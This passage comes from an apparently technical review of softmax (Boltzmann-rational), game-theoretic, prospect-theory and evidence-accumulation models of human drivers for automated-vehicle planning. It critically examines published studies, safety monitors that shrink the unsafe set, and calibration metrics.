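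Both probing methods repeat the mismatch between learning and planning. They update the probabilities of the driver types with the softmax, but plan each probe as if every type always took its preferred action. Suppose an attentive driver prefers slowing by 2 points, a distracted one prefers carrying on by 2 points, and β = 1. Starting from even odds, the planner predicts that a probe will put 88 per cent probability on the correct type. Under the softmax, however, the driver would take the less preferred action in 12 per cent of probes, which would put 88 per cent on the wrong type.

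### Letting β set the safety margin

Another way to deal with an unreliable model is to keep the planner unchanged and add a safety monitor, a separate program that takes over the controls when a collision is near. A common type calculates the unsafe set, which is every situation from which the car could not avoid a crash if the human did the worst thing physically possible. This monitor interrupts constantly because it guards against behaviour that people seldom show.

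In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) shrink the unsafe set when the human behaves as a game predicts. The monitor keeps a probability for each combination of the human's role (leader or follower) and β (0.1, 1 or 20), and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in Fisac and colleagues' work on people walking. It averages the softmax forecasts, weighted by these probabilities, and discards every candidate trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less. It then takes the hardest braking, acceleration and steering in the remaining trajectories as the limits on what the human might do, and looks up the unsafe set for those limits.

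When the weight is on β = 20, a trajectory one point worse than the best is about 500 million times less likely, so the set is small and contains only near-optimal driving. When the human does something that doesn't fit either role in the game, the weight moves to β = 0.1 and the set includes nearly every trajectory. The set is also slow to shrink again. If there are 100 candidates, each has a probability of about 0.01 when β is close to zero, so even an odd manoeuvre stays in the set until the weight on such a β drops to about 10 per cent.

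The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner in simulation, with 20 encounters for each figure.

| Simulated human | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adaptive set | Highway, full set | Highway, adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs ended in a collision, though 20 runs without one are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent. Both parts of the model were necessary. When Tian and colleagues removed β and kept the roles, the car collided in 25 per cent of encounters with a human who ignored it. When they kept β but assumed that the human never reacts to the car, confidence stayed low even with a human who played the game well, and the override rate rose back to 24.7.

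They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive set flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the full set did, but real drivers still entered it. Drivers even entered the smallest set the method could produce, calculated from what the other driver actually did next.

### How fast trust returns

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies β to Trajectron++, a neural network predictor that has no reward function. Trajectron++ forecasts a driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve, and the method divides the curve's variance by β. The softmax widens in the same way, since its variance around a quadratic peak in value is proportional to 1/β. The method lets β range from 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged, down to a lower bound that the designer chooses. With a bound of 0.03, the curve can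 become 5.8 times as wide.

In the main case, taken from a recorded scene, an automated car approaches an intersection at 21 m/s while a stationary car in the rightmost lane begins a U-turn. Trajectron++ predicts that the stationary car will stay put or creep forward. As the turn begins, β falls and the forecast spreads across the automated car's path. The automated car detects the danger 52.46 metres before the stop line and brakes at a moderate 4.2 m/s². With β fixed at 1, it detects the danger 10.49 metres before the line. It needs 22 metres to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s², so it enters the intersection and the two cars collide. In a second case, where a driver runs a stop sign, the detection distances are 47.8 metres when β can change and 5.83 metres when it is fixed.

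The lower bound also controls how soon the car trusts the forecast again. In the U-turn, trust fell equally sharply for every bound that Nakamura and Bansal tried, but it returned later when the bound was higher. This happens because the program uses Bayes' rule to compare only two hypotheses, β = 1 and β at the bound. With two controls, the bell curve's peak height is proportional to β. An action that exactly matches the forecast therefore multiplies the odds in favour of trust by 1 divided by the bound, which is 33 for a bound of 0.03 but only 3.3 for a bound of 0.3. An action five standard deviations from the forecast cuts the odds by a factor of thousands with either bound. A designer who raises the bound to limit how cautious the car can become also makes the caution last longer.

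These cases show how the mechanism works but not how reliable it is. Nakamura and Bansal picked two scenes in which they expected the predictor to fail, and tuned the bound by hand until both ended safely. "Assurances" is also a strong word, since for each control the car guards against only the central 7.5 per cent of the forecast's probability. At the lowest confidence, that range is wide enough to cover about 41 per cent of the original forecast.

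### The human as a follower

The nested planner assumes that the human never tries to influence the car. If a main-road driver also expects to lead, the prediction is badly wrong. In the merge game with β = 1, a softmax leader goes 87 per cent of the time, while a follower is expected to go only 1.8 per cent of the time. Sadigh concedes that the model would fail in adversarial situations, but argues that over a short horizon people can see what the car is about to do and mostly adapt to it. Frequent replanning also helps if the car detects in time that the human isn't slowing.

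Sun and colleagues proposed their courtesy term partly because they thought game-theoretic planning was making automated cars more aggressive. In a later summary, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh calls the actions such planning produces "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The simulator studies best support the claim that they are more assertive, because the studies measured whether people gave way, not how often they would crash.

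Probing doesn't answer the objection, because the attentive and distracted drivers are both modelled as followers and differ only in their rewards. Tian and colleagues allow for a human leader, but only in the monitor. Their planner always treats the human as a follower, which they present as an example of the planning errors that a monitor has to detect.

### What recent planners keep

*ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how the automated car and other road users influence each other. Its planner is a neural network that predicts from camera images how the scene will develop, and it combines these predictions with level-k reasoning by the automated car and every other road user.

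This design keeps the best response but drops the explicit reward and β. Ma and colleagues consider rewards for real traffic too hard to specify, so they train the network to reproduce what recorded drivers did given the actions of those around them. The network's output is random, like a softmax choice, but no single parameter controls the amount of randomness.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, ReWAM scored 90.6 out of 100, against 90.4 for the next best method. Ma and colleagues report larger gains in crowded scenes. However, the other road users in NAVSIM do not react to the car under test, so the score can't measure whether the predicted reactions are right.

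Learning responses directly avoids the false certainty of modelling the driver as an exact maximiser, but it only works for situations like those in the recordings. If no recorded driver reversed at an intersection to let someone through, the network cannot learn how people respond to that move. A planner with a reward function can at least calculate a response to a move that nobody has tried, although the prediction may be wrong. Lu and colleagues still use the running estimate of β in their 2026 forecasts for robots among pedestrians, to decide how far to trust the model.

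## How well do the learned models predict real drivers?

Sadigh's planner influenced people in a driving simulator, but that does not show that its driver model predicts what people do in traffic. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) tested this kind of model on recordings of German motorways. The model did badly, partly because of its reward function and partly because of the test setup.

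### An IRL driver on the motorway

Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model from the planner's published equations and code. Their reward has the same features as Sadigh's, except the one for heading. The feature for closeness to other cars is a bell-shaped function centred on each car. The researchers fixed its width and length beforehand, so fitting changes only its height. The speed feature is the squared difference between the driver's speed and preferred speed. The researchers could not know the preferred speed, so they used the highest speed in that driver's recording.

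They used all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 of the highD recordings. They excluded lane changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward has no feature for that rule. They fitted separate reward weights to each lane change, using Levine and Koltun's local approximation.

Fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. The approximation includes the logarithm of a determinant, which is undefined when the determinant is negative. The determinant can become negative when the weight on the speed difference turns positive, which would mean that the driver likes to be away from the preferred speed. In 97 per cent of the failed fits, the likelihood pushed this weight strongly upwards from the start. This happened in none of the 100 successful fits that the researchers checked. Their choice of preferred speed probably contributed,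 because a driver who follows a truck at 25 m/s and then overtakes at 33 m/s spends much of the recording well below that speed. Forcing the weight to stay negative might have rescued some of these fits, but the researchers did not try it.

For the other 3,279 lane changes, they placed a simulated driver with the fitted weights in the same scene as the human. The simulated driver knew exactly how the surrounding cars would move and always chose the plan with the highest reward.

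| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If the failed fits also count, the model reproduced only 24 per cent of the original lane changes.

Even the successful lane changes were too tight. As the simulated car crossed the lane line, its closing speed divided by the gap to the car ahead averaged 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for the humans. At those rates, the simulated car would hit the car ahead in about 2 seconds if neither changed speed, and the human driver would in about 5. An automated car that relied on the model would drive too cautiously around other drivers, because the model predicts that they will cut in closer than they do. When the model wrongly predicted that a driver would stay in lane,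 the car might accelerate into the space that driver was about to take.

The collisions happen because the fitted reward gives too little weight to closeness to other cars. People who change lanes on a busy motorway often move close to cars in the next lane, and this reward can explain the move only if closeness is nearly harmless. But even with that low weight, a simulated driver loses a little by moving towards the cars in the next lane, so it stays where it is. It then catches up with the car ahead and hits it, because the same low weight means a collision carries only a small penalty. Fitting the weights to real driving made the predictions worse, since with hand-picked weights this reward would probably have predicted lane changes at the wrong moment instead of collisions.

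### How much of the failure is due to the test?

The best defence of the model is that its planning horizon was too short. The simulated drivers planned five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. At the highest sideways acceleration the researchers allowed, 1.63 m/s², a car that starts without sideways motion moves about 3 centimetres in that time, so no plan could reach the next lane, about 4 metres away, or include the benefit of getting past a truck. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which models 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, considers planning depths of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of frames from the earlier planner and the frame rate from highD, and left longer horizons for later work.

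They also fitted each set of weights to a single lane change. They expect that more recordings would help only slightly, because they think the problem lies in the features. This is convincing for the shape of the hill around each car, but less so for the low weight on closeness. Other recordings of the same driver would mostly show the driver keeping a distance from the car ahead, which would raise that weight. However, testing each simulated driver in the same scene that its weights were fitted to should have helped the model.

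The simplified dynamics used for fitting are a more awkward problem. They let the driver set the car's speed directly in both directions, whereas the simulated driver in the test could only accelerate or brake. Siebinga and colleagues say the simplification is justified because they wanted to learn the reward, not how people operate a car. But the weights were fitted by comparing each choice with its alternatives, and the alternatives in the test were different. A car drifting sideways at 1 m/s needs about 0.6 seconds to stop drifting, three times the planning horizon, so some of the cars that left the road may simply have overshot the lane.

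The last defence of the model is that the fitting method assumes noisy choices, but the simulated drivers always took the better option, even when it was only slightly better, as the human in Sadigh's planner does. The test also included only people who had changed lanes, so it did not measure how well the model predicts when drivers will stay in their lane.

Real drivers vary a great deal. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *Uncovering variability in human driving behavior through automatic extraction*, searched the highD dataset for the 250 scenes most similar to a chosen scene in which a driver in the right-hand lane could either follow the vehicle ahead or move into a wide gap on the left. Within 3 seconds, 10 per cent of the drivers changed lanes, 25 per cent slowed down by more than 1 per cent and 65 per cent did neither. The best single prediction for this scene is therefore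 "neither", which misses every lane change. Some of the variation may be predictable from the driver's own speed, because the search matched only the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars.

Noise can explain some of the cases where a simulated driver stayed behind the car ahead, but not the collisions. None of the human drivers collided, and a softmax driver with the same low weight on closeness would also collide often.

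Siebinga and colleagues expect other IRL models that judge danger by distance alone to fail in the same way, but say that models with different features need their own tests. Huang and colleagues' model, which measured closeness in seconds and looked 5 seconds ahead, predicted highway drivers much better, although the scoring was generous. The motorway result is therefore strong evidence against the reward and horizon Siebinga and colleagues tested together, but only weak evidence against learning drivers' rewards in general.

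### Which account of reasoning fits best?

Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models of how drivers choose at the intersection in Waterloo, using the same reward in all of them. They set the reward by hand, with half the weight on giving way to pedestrians and a quarter each on distance from other vehicles and on progress. A different reward might have changed the ranking, and they name learning the weights from data as a next step.

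Sarkar and Czarnecki's models also differ in which trajectories a driver considers for other cars. In the simplest version, the driver considers one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre of another car. The others add the extremes of that manoeuvre, or random variations on it. Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted each model to 75 per cent of the data and scored it by the probability it gave to the manoeuvres in the rest, repeating this 30 times with different splits.

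The Nash equilibrium with softmax errors was the most accurate model only when drivers were modelled as considering several trajectories per manoeuvre. With one trajectory, it predicted worse than every other model. A planner that has time for only one trajectory per manoeuvre would therefore do better with a simpler model of how drivers reason.

The situation affected β far more than the choice of model did. For drivers preparing to turn left, the average β ranged from 12.5 to 27.7 across the 25 models. For drivers making a right turn, it ranged from 174 to 861. It was also high when the light was red. These high values probably arise because a driver waiting at a red light or halfway round a corner usually has one obvious option, which even a rough reward function will pick out, rather than because drivers are more rational in those situations. If a planner used the β from one part of the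 intersection everywhere, its predictions would have far too much confidence in some places and too little in others.

A follow-up, *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021), compared models on 1,678 games from Waterloo and from German intersections. A level-k model with softmax responses matched 18 to 44 per cent of the drivers, depending on the type of turn, the location and β. A simple rule, to wait if there is a safe enough way to do so, matched 82 to 92 per cent.

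This comparison is unfair to the softmax. The rule scored a match whenever the driver's action was among those it allowed, whereas the softmax model had to give that action a probability of at least 0.5. With ten trajectories and values between −1 and 1, a softmax with β = 1 can never give one trajectory a probability above about 0.45. Every model's safety threshold could also vary to fit each driver. The opposite rule, which favours going, matched exactly the games that the first rule missed. Sarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the two rules together describe human driving well, but "always wait" and "always go" would also cover every driver between them.

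### A calibrated game in Washington

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, tested whether modelling how drivers react to each other improves predictions, using evening rush-hour recordings of four intersections in Washington, D.C. In their game, each driver has a preferred speed, a reaction delay and eight weights on goals such as accelerating smoothly, staying behind the car ahead and keeping clear of crossing traffic. The drivers' plans form a Nash equilibrium, with no softmax noise. The researchers use the equilibrium to calculate how a conflict ends, and don't claim that drivers solve games.

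The program fitted these ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles and reproduced their positions with an average error of 1.00 metre. But its inputs in this step included where and when each vehicle ended up. For 96 other vehicles, it received only the starting positions and speeds, the routes, and the average parameters of drivers making the same kind of turn at the same kind of intersection. It also set the reaction delay to zero, because the average delay did not generalise to new drivers.

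The error then rose to 7.42 metres, averaged over recordings of about 8 seconds. At the average recorded speed of 3.2 m/s, that is a little over 2 seconds of driving. Most of the error lay along the path rather than to the side, so the simulated cars generally took the right path at the wrong time. The recordings do not include the timing of the traffic lights, which explains part of the timing error.

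Khakpour and colleagues compared the game with four alternatives. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, has fixed rules for following and giving way. The IRL model is the maximum-entropy method of Wu and colleagues. The other two are versions of the game. In the independent version, each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the others, and in the cooperative version, all drivers minimise their combined costs. The table gives the average position errors in metres from a ten-fold cross-validation, in which the program predicted each tenth of the 370 training scenes using parameters fitted to the other nine. A partner is a vehicle within 20 metres that is either ahead or on a conflicting path.

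| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with a partner | 298 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent version | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative version | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game's prediction error is 0.93 metres lower than the IRL model's, but modelling interaction does not explain this lead. Among the 96 held-out vehicles, the lead was larger for those without an interaction partner (1.17 metres) than for those with one (0.25 metres). Among other differences, the IRL model uses different features, is limited to a set of sampled trajectories, and has one reward for all drivers, whereas the game has averages for six groups of drivers. The grouping explains little of the lead, since replacing the six averages with a single one increased the game's error by only 0.13 metres.

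The comparison with the independent version is more informative, because the two models differ only in how drivers take account of each other. The game's error is 0.47 metres lower for vehicles with a partner and 0.07 metres lower for those without, as one would expect if mutual reaction matters. The improvement is modest, about 6 per cent of the error. Part of it may be due to the independent version's poor fixed forecast, in which each driver expects the others to head for their destinations as if the road were empty.

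Drivers in the cooperative version do adapt their plans to each other, so that objection doesn't apply to it. The game still predicts vehicles with a partner 0.42 metres more accurately than the cooperative version does, which suggests that these drivers looked after their own interests. But when the models were also given where each vehicle would end up, though not when, the five average position errors ranged from 4.09 to 4.41 metres, with no statistically significant differences.

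### Weights that the recordings could not determine

Khakpour and colleagues also checked which parameters can be determined from the recordings. For 120 drivers, they varied one parameter at a time and measured how much the position error changed. Changing the weight on avoiding crossing traffic made no meaningful difference to the error for 71 per cent of the drivers who had a vehicle crossing their path. Changing the weight on steering effort made no meaningful difference for half of all drivers.

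The conflict weight multiplies a penalty that depends on the predicted distance d between two cars over the next 1.5 seconds. The penalty is proportional to exp(−d²/18), with d in metres. At 3 metres, it is 61 per cent of its maximum. But in the recordings, the median predicted distance between crossing cars was 9 to 13 metres. The penalty is about 1 per cent of its maximum at 9 metres and practically zero at 13 metres, so even a much larger weight has very little effect. Because drivers avoided close encounters, the recordings provide little evidence of how strongly they wanted to avoid them.

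The fitting procedure could not determine the steering weight for a different reason. It scored only positions, and the steering weight hardly affects where the car goes because another term in the model already holds the car to its lane. The weight does affect how smoothly the car turns, so the researchers chose it using the recorded turns, which had a median peak sideways acceleration of 1.59 m/s². The chosen weight gave 1.89 m/s².

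The conflict and steering weights both matter in tighter encounters. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 such encounters based on 12 recorded pairs of vehicles, shifting one vehicle so that both would reach the conflict point within 2 seconds of each other. Raising the conflict weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share of encounters that ended in a collision from 43 to 12 per cent. Adding the chosen steering weight and a much larger penalty for contact eliminated the remaining collisions.

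Yet combining the higher conflict weight with the chosen steering weight lowered the cross-validation error only from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. Two models can therefore predict ordinary traffic almost equally well but behave very differently in dangerous encounters. Choosing the weights to prevent collisions makes a simulator safer, but it isn't evidence of what real drivers would do in those encounters.

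### Decisions, trajectories and probabilities

A test should use drivers who played no part in the fitting. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) refits a maximum-entropy model ten times, each time leaving out one of ten pairs of drivers. On average, the model ranked the left-out drivers' actual choices at 0.898 among the candidates, where 1 is the best and 0.5 is chance. New places are a harder test. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) used *STEP*, a system for comparing prediction models, to test a neural network called Wayformer on German roundabouts. Its average error was 1.36 metres after training on such roundabouts but 3.21 metres after training mostly on American roads. The Washington cross-validation used the same four intersections throughout, so it did not test prediction in new places.

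Distance from the real trajectory is not enough to judge a model's predictions. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a predicted path that hits a car in the next lane may be only slightly to one side of the path the human drove. They recommend checking the manoeuvre first, then comparing gaps and timing only where the manoeuvre is right. In the Washington test, the IRL model brought the centres of two vehicles within 2 metres of each other in 5 of 90 held-out pairs. The real drivers never came that close, and neither did the game when it had the same information. This difference does not show up in the average position errors.

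Schumann and colleagues also found that the network that predicts trajectories best can be worse than another at predicting decisions. They tested whether networks could predict if a driver entering one of the roundabouts would go ahead of a car already inside. The table compares Wayformer with FJMP, a network that predicts all the vehicles in a scene together.

| Measure | Wayformer | FJMP |
|---|---|---|
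| Average distance from the real trajectory, best of six predictions | 1.36 m | 2.02 m |
| Chance of ranking a driver who went above one who yielded | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Calibration error | 0.500 | 0.259 |

Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probability of an event and how often it happens. Both networks almost perfectly separate the drivers who go from those who yield, but their calibration error is large. Scoring only the best of six predictions does not measure this error, because a network can score well by covering every possibility, even if it assigns them the wrong probabilities.

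Calibration is especially important for Boltzmann-rational models because they are meant to supply probabilities. The 250 similar motorway scenes show how a poorly chosen score can fail to distinguish a well-calibrated model from a poorly calibrated one. Suppose drivers change lanes in 10 per cent of these scenes, slow down in 25 per cent and do neither in 65 per cent, and three models give the following probabilities for those outcomes.

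| Predicted probabilities | Correct top prediction | Average log-likelihood | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.25, 0.65 | 65% | −0.86 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 65% | −1.02 | 0.105 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 65% | −∞ | 0.195 |

All three are equally accurate, although the last one rules out a lane change that one driver in ten makes. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) rejects accuracy as a score for this reason and uses likelihood, which is highest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) instead recommend the squared error between predicted and observed frequencies. Likelihood sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something a driver does. That seems appropriate for a car that has to share the road with that driver, but it also means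 that one mislabelled recording can decide a comparison.

A well-calibrated model can also be uninformative. If it gave the first row's probabilities in every scene, its predictions could be right on average without distinguishing the drivers who were about to pull out from those who weren't. By contrast, Song's cut-in models carried some information about who would cut in but were less accurate than always predicting "stay".

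Wu and colleagues scored their IRL model on distance, on how closely it reproduced the drivers' features, and on the likelihood of the real trajectories. Khakpour and colleagues used only the same model's single best trajectory, so their comparison did not test whether its probabilities were accurate.

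## In what ways do drivers depart from noisy maximisation?

Real drivers seem to break three restrictions of softmax choice models. With two options and β at or above zero, the softmax never gives the worse option a probability above one half. The formula also leaves out time, so it doesn't distinguish a driver who decides at once from one who hesitates for two seconds. And when a model applies the formula afresh at every moment, the next choice depends on earlier ones only through the situation they led to.

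Whatever drivers usually do, some reward function makes it the better option. In the clearest tests of noisy maximisation, experimenters therefore set the reward themselves, for example with money, instead of inferring it from behaviour.

### Risky choices

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) surveyed 30 people online about whether to accelerate or stop at a yellow light. Participants imagined returning a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they accelerated and the light turned red, or pay a fine for returning the car late if they stopped. The light turned red 5 per cent of the time in some questions and 95 per cent in others. Some questions gave the exact chance, some reported how many earlier drivers had met a red light, and some gave no figure. Half of the questions had a time limit of 8 seconds.

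Most participants stopped in every case. When the light nearly always turned red, stopping was the better choice. When it turned red 5 per cent of the time, the expected cost of the ticket was only $25, and Kwon and colleagues had set the fine so that accelerating was better. The softmax cannot predict that most people will stop when accelerating is better. The closest it can get is an even split, at β = 0. The money did affect participants' choices, since they chose the better option 93 per cent of the time when the expected rewards were far apart.

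Kwon and colleagues replace the expected reward with a value from cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between gambles. The theory distorts both rewards and probabilities. A gain R becomes R^α, and a loss of size L becomes −λL^α, where an exponent α below 1 shrinks large amounts more than small ones and a λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains. (Kwon and colleagues allow gains and losses to have different exponents.) A probability p becomes

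w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ = 1, the model leaves probabilities unchanged. With δ = 0.67, it counts a 5 per cent chance as about 12 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as about 84 per cent. It then rescales these weights to add up to 1, uses them to calculate each option's value, and puts the values into the ordinary softmax.

Suppose the late fine is $40 and β is 0.05 per dollar. Without distortion, accelerating costs $25 on average, and the softmax predicts that 32 per cent of drivers stop. With δ = 0.67 and undistorted rewards, accelerating feels like a cost of $61, and the prediction rises to 74 per cent. Distorting the rewards as well, with α = 0.88, would shrink the ticket more than the fine and cancel most of the difference between the two costs. Because every outcome in this example is a loss or zero, λ multiplies both costs equally and can't be distinguished from a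 larger β.

Kwon and colleagues scored prospect theory and the noisy model by the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, where lower is better. Prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the noisy model −3.3. The two did about equally well when the light usually turned red, so prospect theory's advantage came from the low-risk questions.

The reported significance of this difference (p < 0.001) means little, because the test appears to count 30 random draws of the fitted parameters for each condition as observations, not 30 people. It also has 30 observations in a companion survey with 50 participants. The prospect-theory model has six parameters and the Boltzmann model has one, yet Kwon and colleagues report no test on choices held out from the fitting. They acknowledge that the extra parameters could overfit when data are scarce. In simulations, the prospect-theory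 model also fitted reckless drivers who accelerate even when the light nearly always turns red, so it predicts little until its parameters are fitted to data.

The majority who stopped at 5 per cent are better evidence, because no fitting is involved. But participants may also have disliked running red lights, which the stated fines did not account for. In that case, the error would be in the assumed reward rather than in the softmax.

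In Kwon and colleagues' other task, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. They could choose a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 that collapsed four times out of five. The expected rewards were 20 and 21, and people usually built the stable tower. This choice lowered their expected reward by only one point, but a robot that predicted they would build the unstable tower kept reaching for the wrong cup. In a laboratory test with ten people, the robot that used prospect theory finished sooner.

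### Prospect theory at a roundabout

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, learned a prospect-theory model from 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout in the INTERACTION dataset. A driver about to enter can go ahead of a car already inside or yield to it. Going ahead is a gamble on whether the other driver gives way, and the entering driver has to judge the odds for themselves.

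They first used inverse reinforcement learning to fit weights on speed, acceleration, jerk and safety to trajectories that involved no such decision. From these weights, they calculated the reward for yielding, for going when the other driver gives way, and for going but then having to brake. They calculated the probability that the other driver gives way from the two cars' times to the crossing point, so that a driver who would arrive one second earlier has a 73 per cent chance of being let through. Finally, they fitted α and δ to the drivers' decisions, with β in effect fixed at 1.

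The fitted α was 0.98, so rewards were almost undistorted, while δ was 0.67, as in the yellow-light example. The model predicted 95.45 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82 per cent for a rule based only on times to the crossing point. Those figures would match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, a difference of three cases. Sun and colleagues also trained a neural network, which scored 97 per cent when training and test clips could come from the same encounter, but only 65 per cent when they could not.

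The model has only two extra exponents and needed far less data than the network. But Sun and colleagues did not compare it with the same model at α = δ = 1, which is the ordinary softmax with undistorted probabilities, so the good predictions may come from the learned rewards rather than the exponents. For the outcome in which the other driver does not give way, the published formula also wrongly uses the weight for the outcome in which that driver does. If this is more than a misprint, the fitted δ doesn't show that drivers overestimate small risks.

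Another approach models drivers as adjusting their behaviour to keep the risk they feel close to a target level, rather than maximising a reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, reports that such models match recorded driving better than algorithms that maximise efficiency. A fairer test would compare them with maximising models whose reward includes safety.

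### Decisions at particular moments

In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people merge in linked simulators, which recorded how drivers used the pedals as well as where the cars went. Video of traffic shows only where the cars went. Each participant saw the road from above and controlled only the accelerator and brake. The drivers took control as their cars left a tunnel on a collision course, and neither had right of way. The researchers asked them to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times, for a total of 990 merges, 28 of which ended in a collision.

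The starting conditions largely determined which driver went first. When neither driver had an advantage, each went first about half the time. In five of the other ten conditions, the same driver went first in every collision-free merge, whichever pair was driving. A sixth condition had one exception, and in the remaining four, the same driver went first in a large majority of merges.

The most useful predictor was the projected lead, meaning how far ahead a car would be at the merge point if both drivers kept their speed. Each extra metre roughly tripled the odds of going first. For the same projected lead, an extra 0.8 m/s of speed divided those odds by about 15, probably because the faster car is usually further back when the drivers take control.

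A softmax over going and yielding can fit these results if the values of the two actions depend on position and speed. But the results suggest that differences between drivers' rewards affect who goes first only when the starting conditions are close. In most merges without a collision, one driver accelerated at first and the other braked, so while still in the tunnel both seem to have expected the same driver to go first. Position and speed may therefore determine which equilibrium the drivers reach when the payoffs of the merge game allow several.

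The pedal data are harder to reconcile with noisy maximisation. Drivers chose a level of acceleration, held it, then switched abruptly to another, so a plot of their speed over time forms triangles. A driver who continuously minimised the squared difference from a preferred speed would produce curves. Independent noise at every step doesn't produce triangles either. If a simulated driver chooses ten times a second and repeats the previous acceleration with probability 0.95, the chance of holding it for two seconds is only 36 per cent.

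Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers satisfice, keeping a plan until it stops being good enough. They accept that drivers may partly optimise when they replan, so a softmax could still describe those choices. The experiment is also limited because each person faced the same opponent 110 times, and because the steering wheel vibrated when they strayed too far from their initial speed, which may have encouraged short, distinct corrections. A follow-up, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), proposes a single model of pedal inputs, safety margins and who goes first.

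A smaller change to the model is to let β vary over time. Lian and colleagues cite a lane-change game in which the drivers' bounded rationality decays over time, and which predicted 91.5 per cent of decisions in NGSIM recordings. Varying β changes how strongly drivers favour higher-reward actions at each moment, but not when they commit to a decision.

### Gathering evidence until it is enough

Evidence-accumulation models predict a driver's choice and its timing together. In the most common version, the drift-diffusion model, a running total starts at zero and moves up or down as evidence arrives, with random noise. The driver goes when the total reaches an upper boundary b and yields when it reaches −b. The drift is the total's average rate of change.

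In the simplest case, the drift is constant and equal to the difference in value between going and yielding, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second. The probability of going is then the softmax with β = 2b. The table shows the effect of b when going is better by one point.

| Boundary b | Equivalent β | Probability of going | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 s |
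| 1.0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 s |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.36 s |

Here β measures caution, and more accurate decisions take longer. The two models make different predictions when the evidence changes during the decision or the total doesn't start in the middle. Suppose b = 1 and the evidence slightly favours yielding, with a drift of −0.2. A driver who starts halfway from the middle to the upper boundary still goes 67 per cent of the time, whereas the softmax always gives the less favoured option a probability below 50 per cent.

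Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *Are you sure?*, applied the model to left turns across oncoming traffic, with 17 people in a driving simulator. A truck blocked the view until it drove off and revealed an oncoming car, 70 or 90 metres away and 5.5 or 6.5 seconds from arriving. The driver pressed a button to go or wait, so the researchers knew when the decision began and ended. The equation for the running total x is

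dx = a(g(t) − g₀) dt + dW

where dW is the noise, a sets the influence of the evidence, g(t) is the size of the gap and g₀ is the size at which the evidence is neutral. The gap combines the time to arrival in seconds with the distance in metres multiplied by a fitted weight of 0.109. The fitted value of g₀ was 14.0.

For a car 90 metres and 6.5 seconds away, the gap is 6.5 + 9.8 = 16.3, which favours going. Both terms shrink as the car approaches, and after about 0.9 seconds the evidence favours waiting. For a car 70 metres and 5.5 seconds away, the initial gap is 13.1, which already favours waiting. The boundaries also move closer together as the gap closes, to represent urgency.

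The model reproduced the main patterns in choices and response times. Drivers accepted larger gaps more often and took longer to decide about them. Bontje and Zgonnikov also asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 5. The model matched these best when it kept gathering evidence for a second after the decision, with an average error of 0.11 points instead of 0.40. A rival model, with separate totals of evidence for going and waiting, fitted the choices and times about equally well but needed ten parameters instead of seven.

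The model has seven parameters, which is a lot for one kind of turn with four starting conditions. Using it also requires knowing when the driver started deciding. In the simulator, the truck determined that time, but on a real road the evidence builds up gradually, so researchers have to guess it.

### How accumulation models compare with others

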